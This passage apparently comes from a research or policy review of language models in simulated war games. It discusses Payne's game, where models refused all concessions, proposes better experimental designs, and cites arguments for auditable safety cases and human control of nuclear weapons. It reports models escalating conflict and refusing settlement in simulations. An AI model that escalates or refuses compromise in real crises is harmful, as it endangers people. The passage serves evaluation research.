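Payne's game came closer to a real test because its models could make concessions of different sizes. They refused to make any, which is a warning sign, but each game still ended with a winner and a loser. A better experiment would score each faction by what it held at the end minus the damage from fighting, and let the factions propose any division. Researchers could then enforce the deals in only some games, to see whether the models fight because they cannot trust each other or because they do not look for a settlement.

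Even then, nothing real would be at stake. League and Dawson note that even human players are biased towards action in war games in a way they are not in real crises.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, adds that a language model sometimes acts as both player and referee, so its text determines what a side attempts and what happens next. A simulated war may then escalate because of the referee's rulings. Matlin argues that nobody should base military plans on such games without a safety case that others can audit, and that for now the games should be used to look for failures in models that influence decisions. In a nuclear crisis, these models are more likely to advise than to control weapons, since seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, according to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026).
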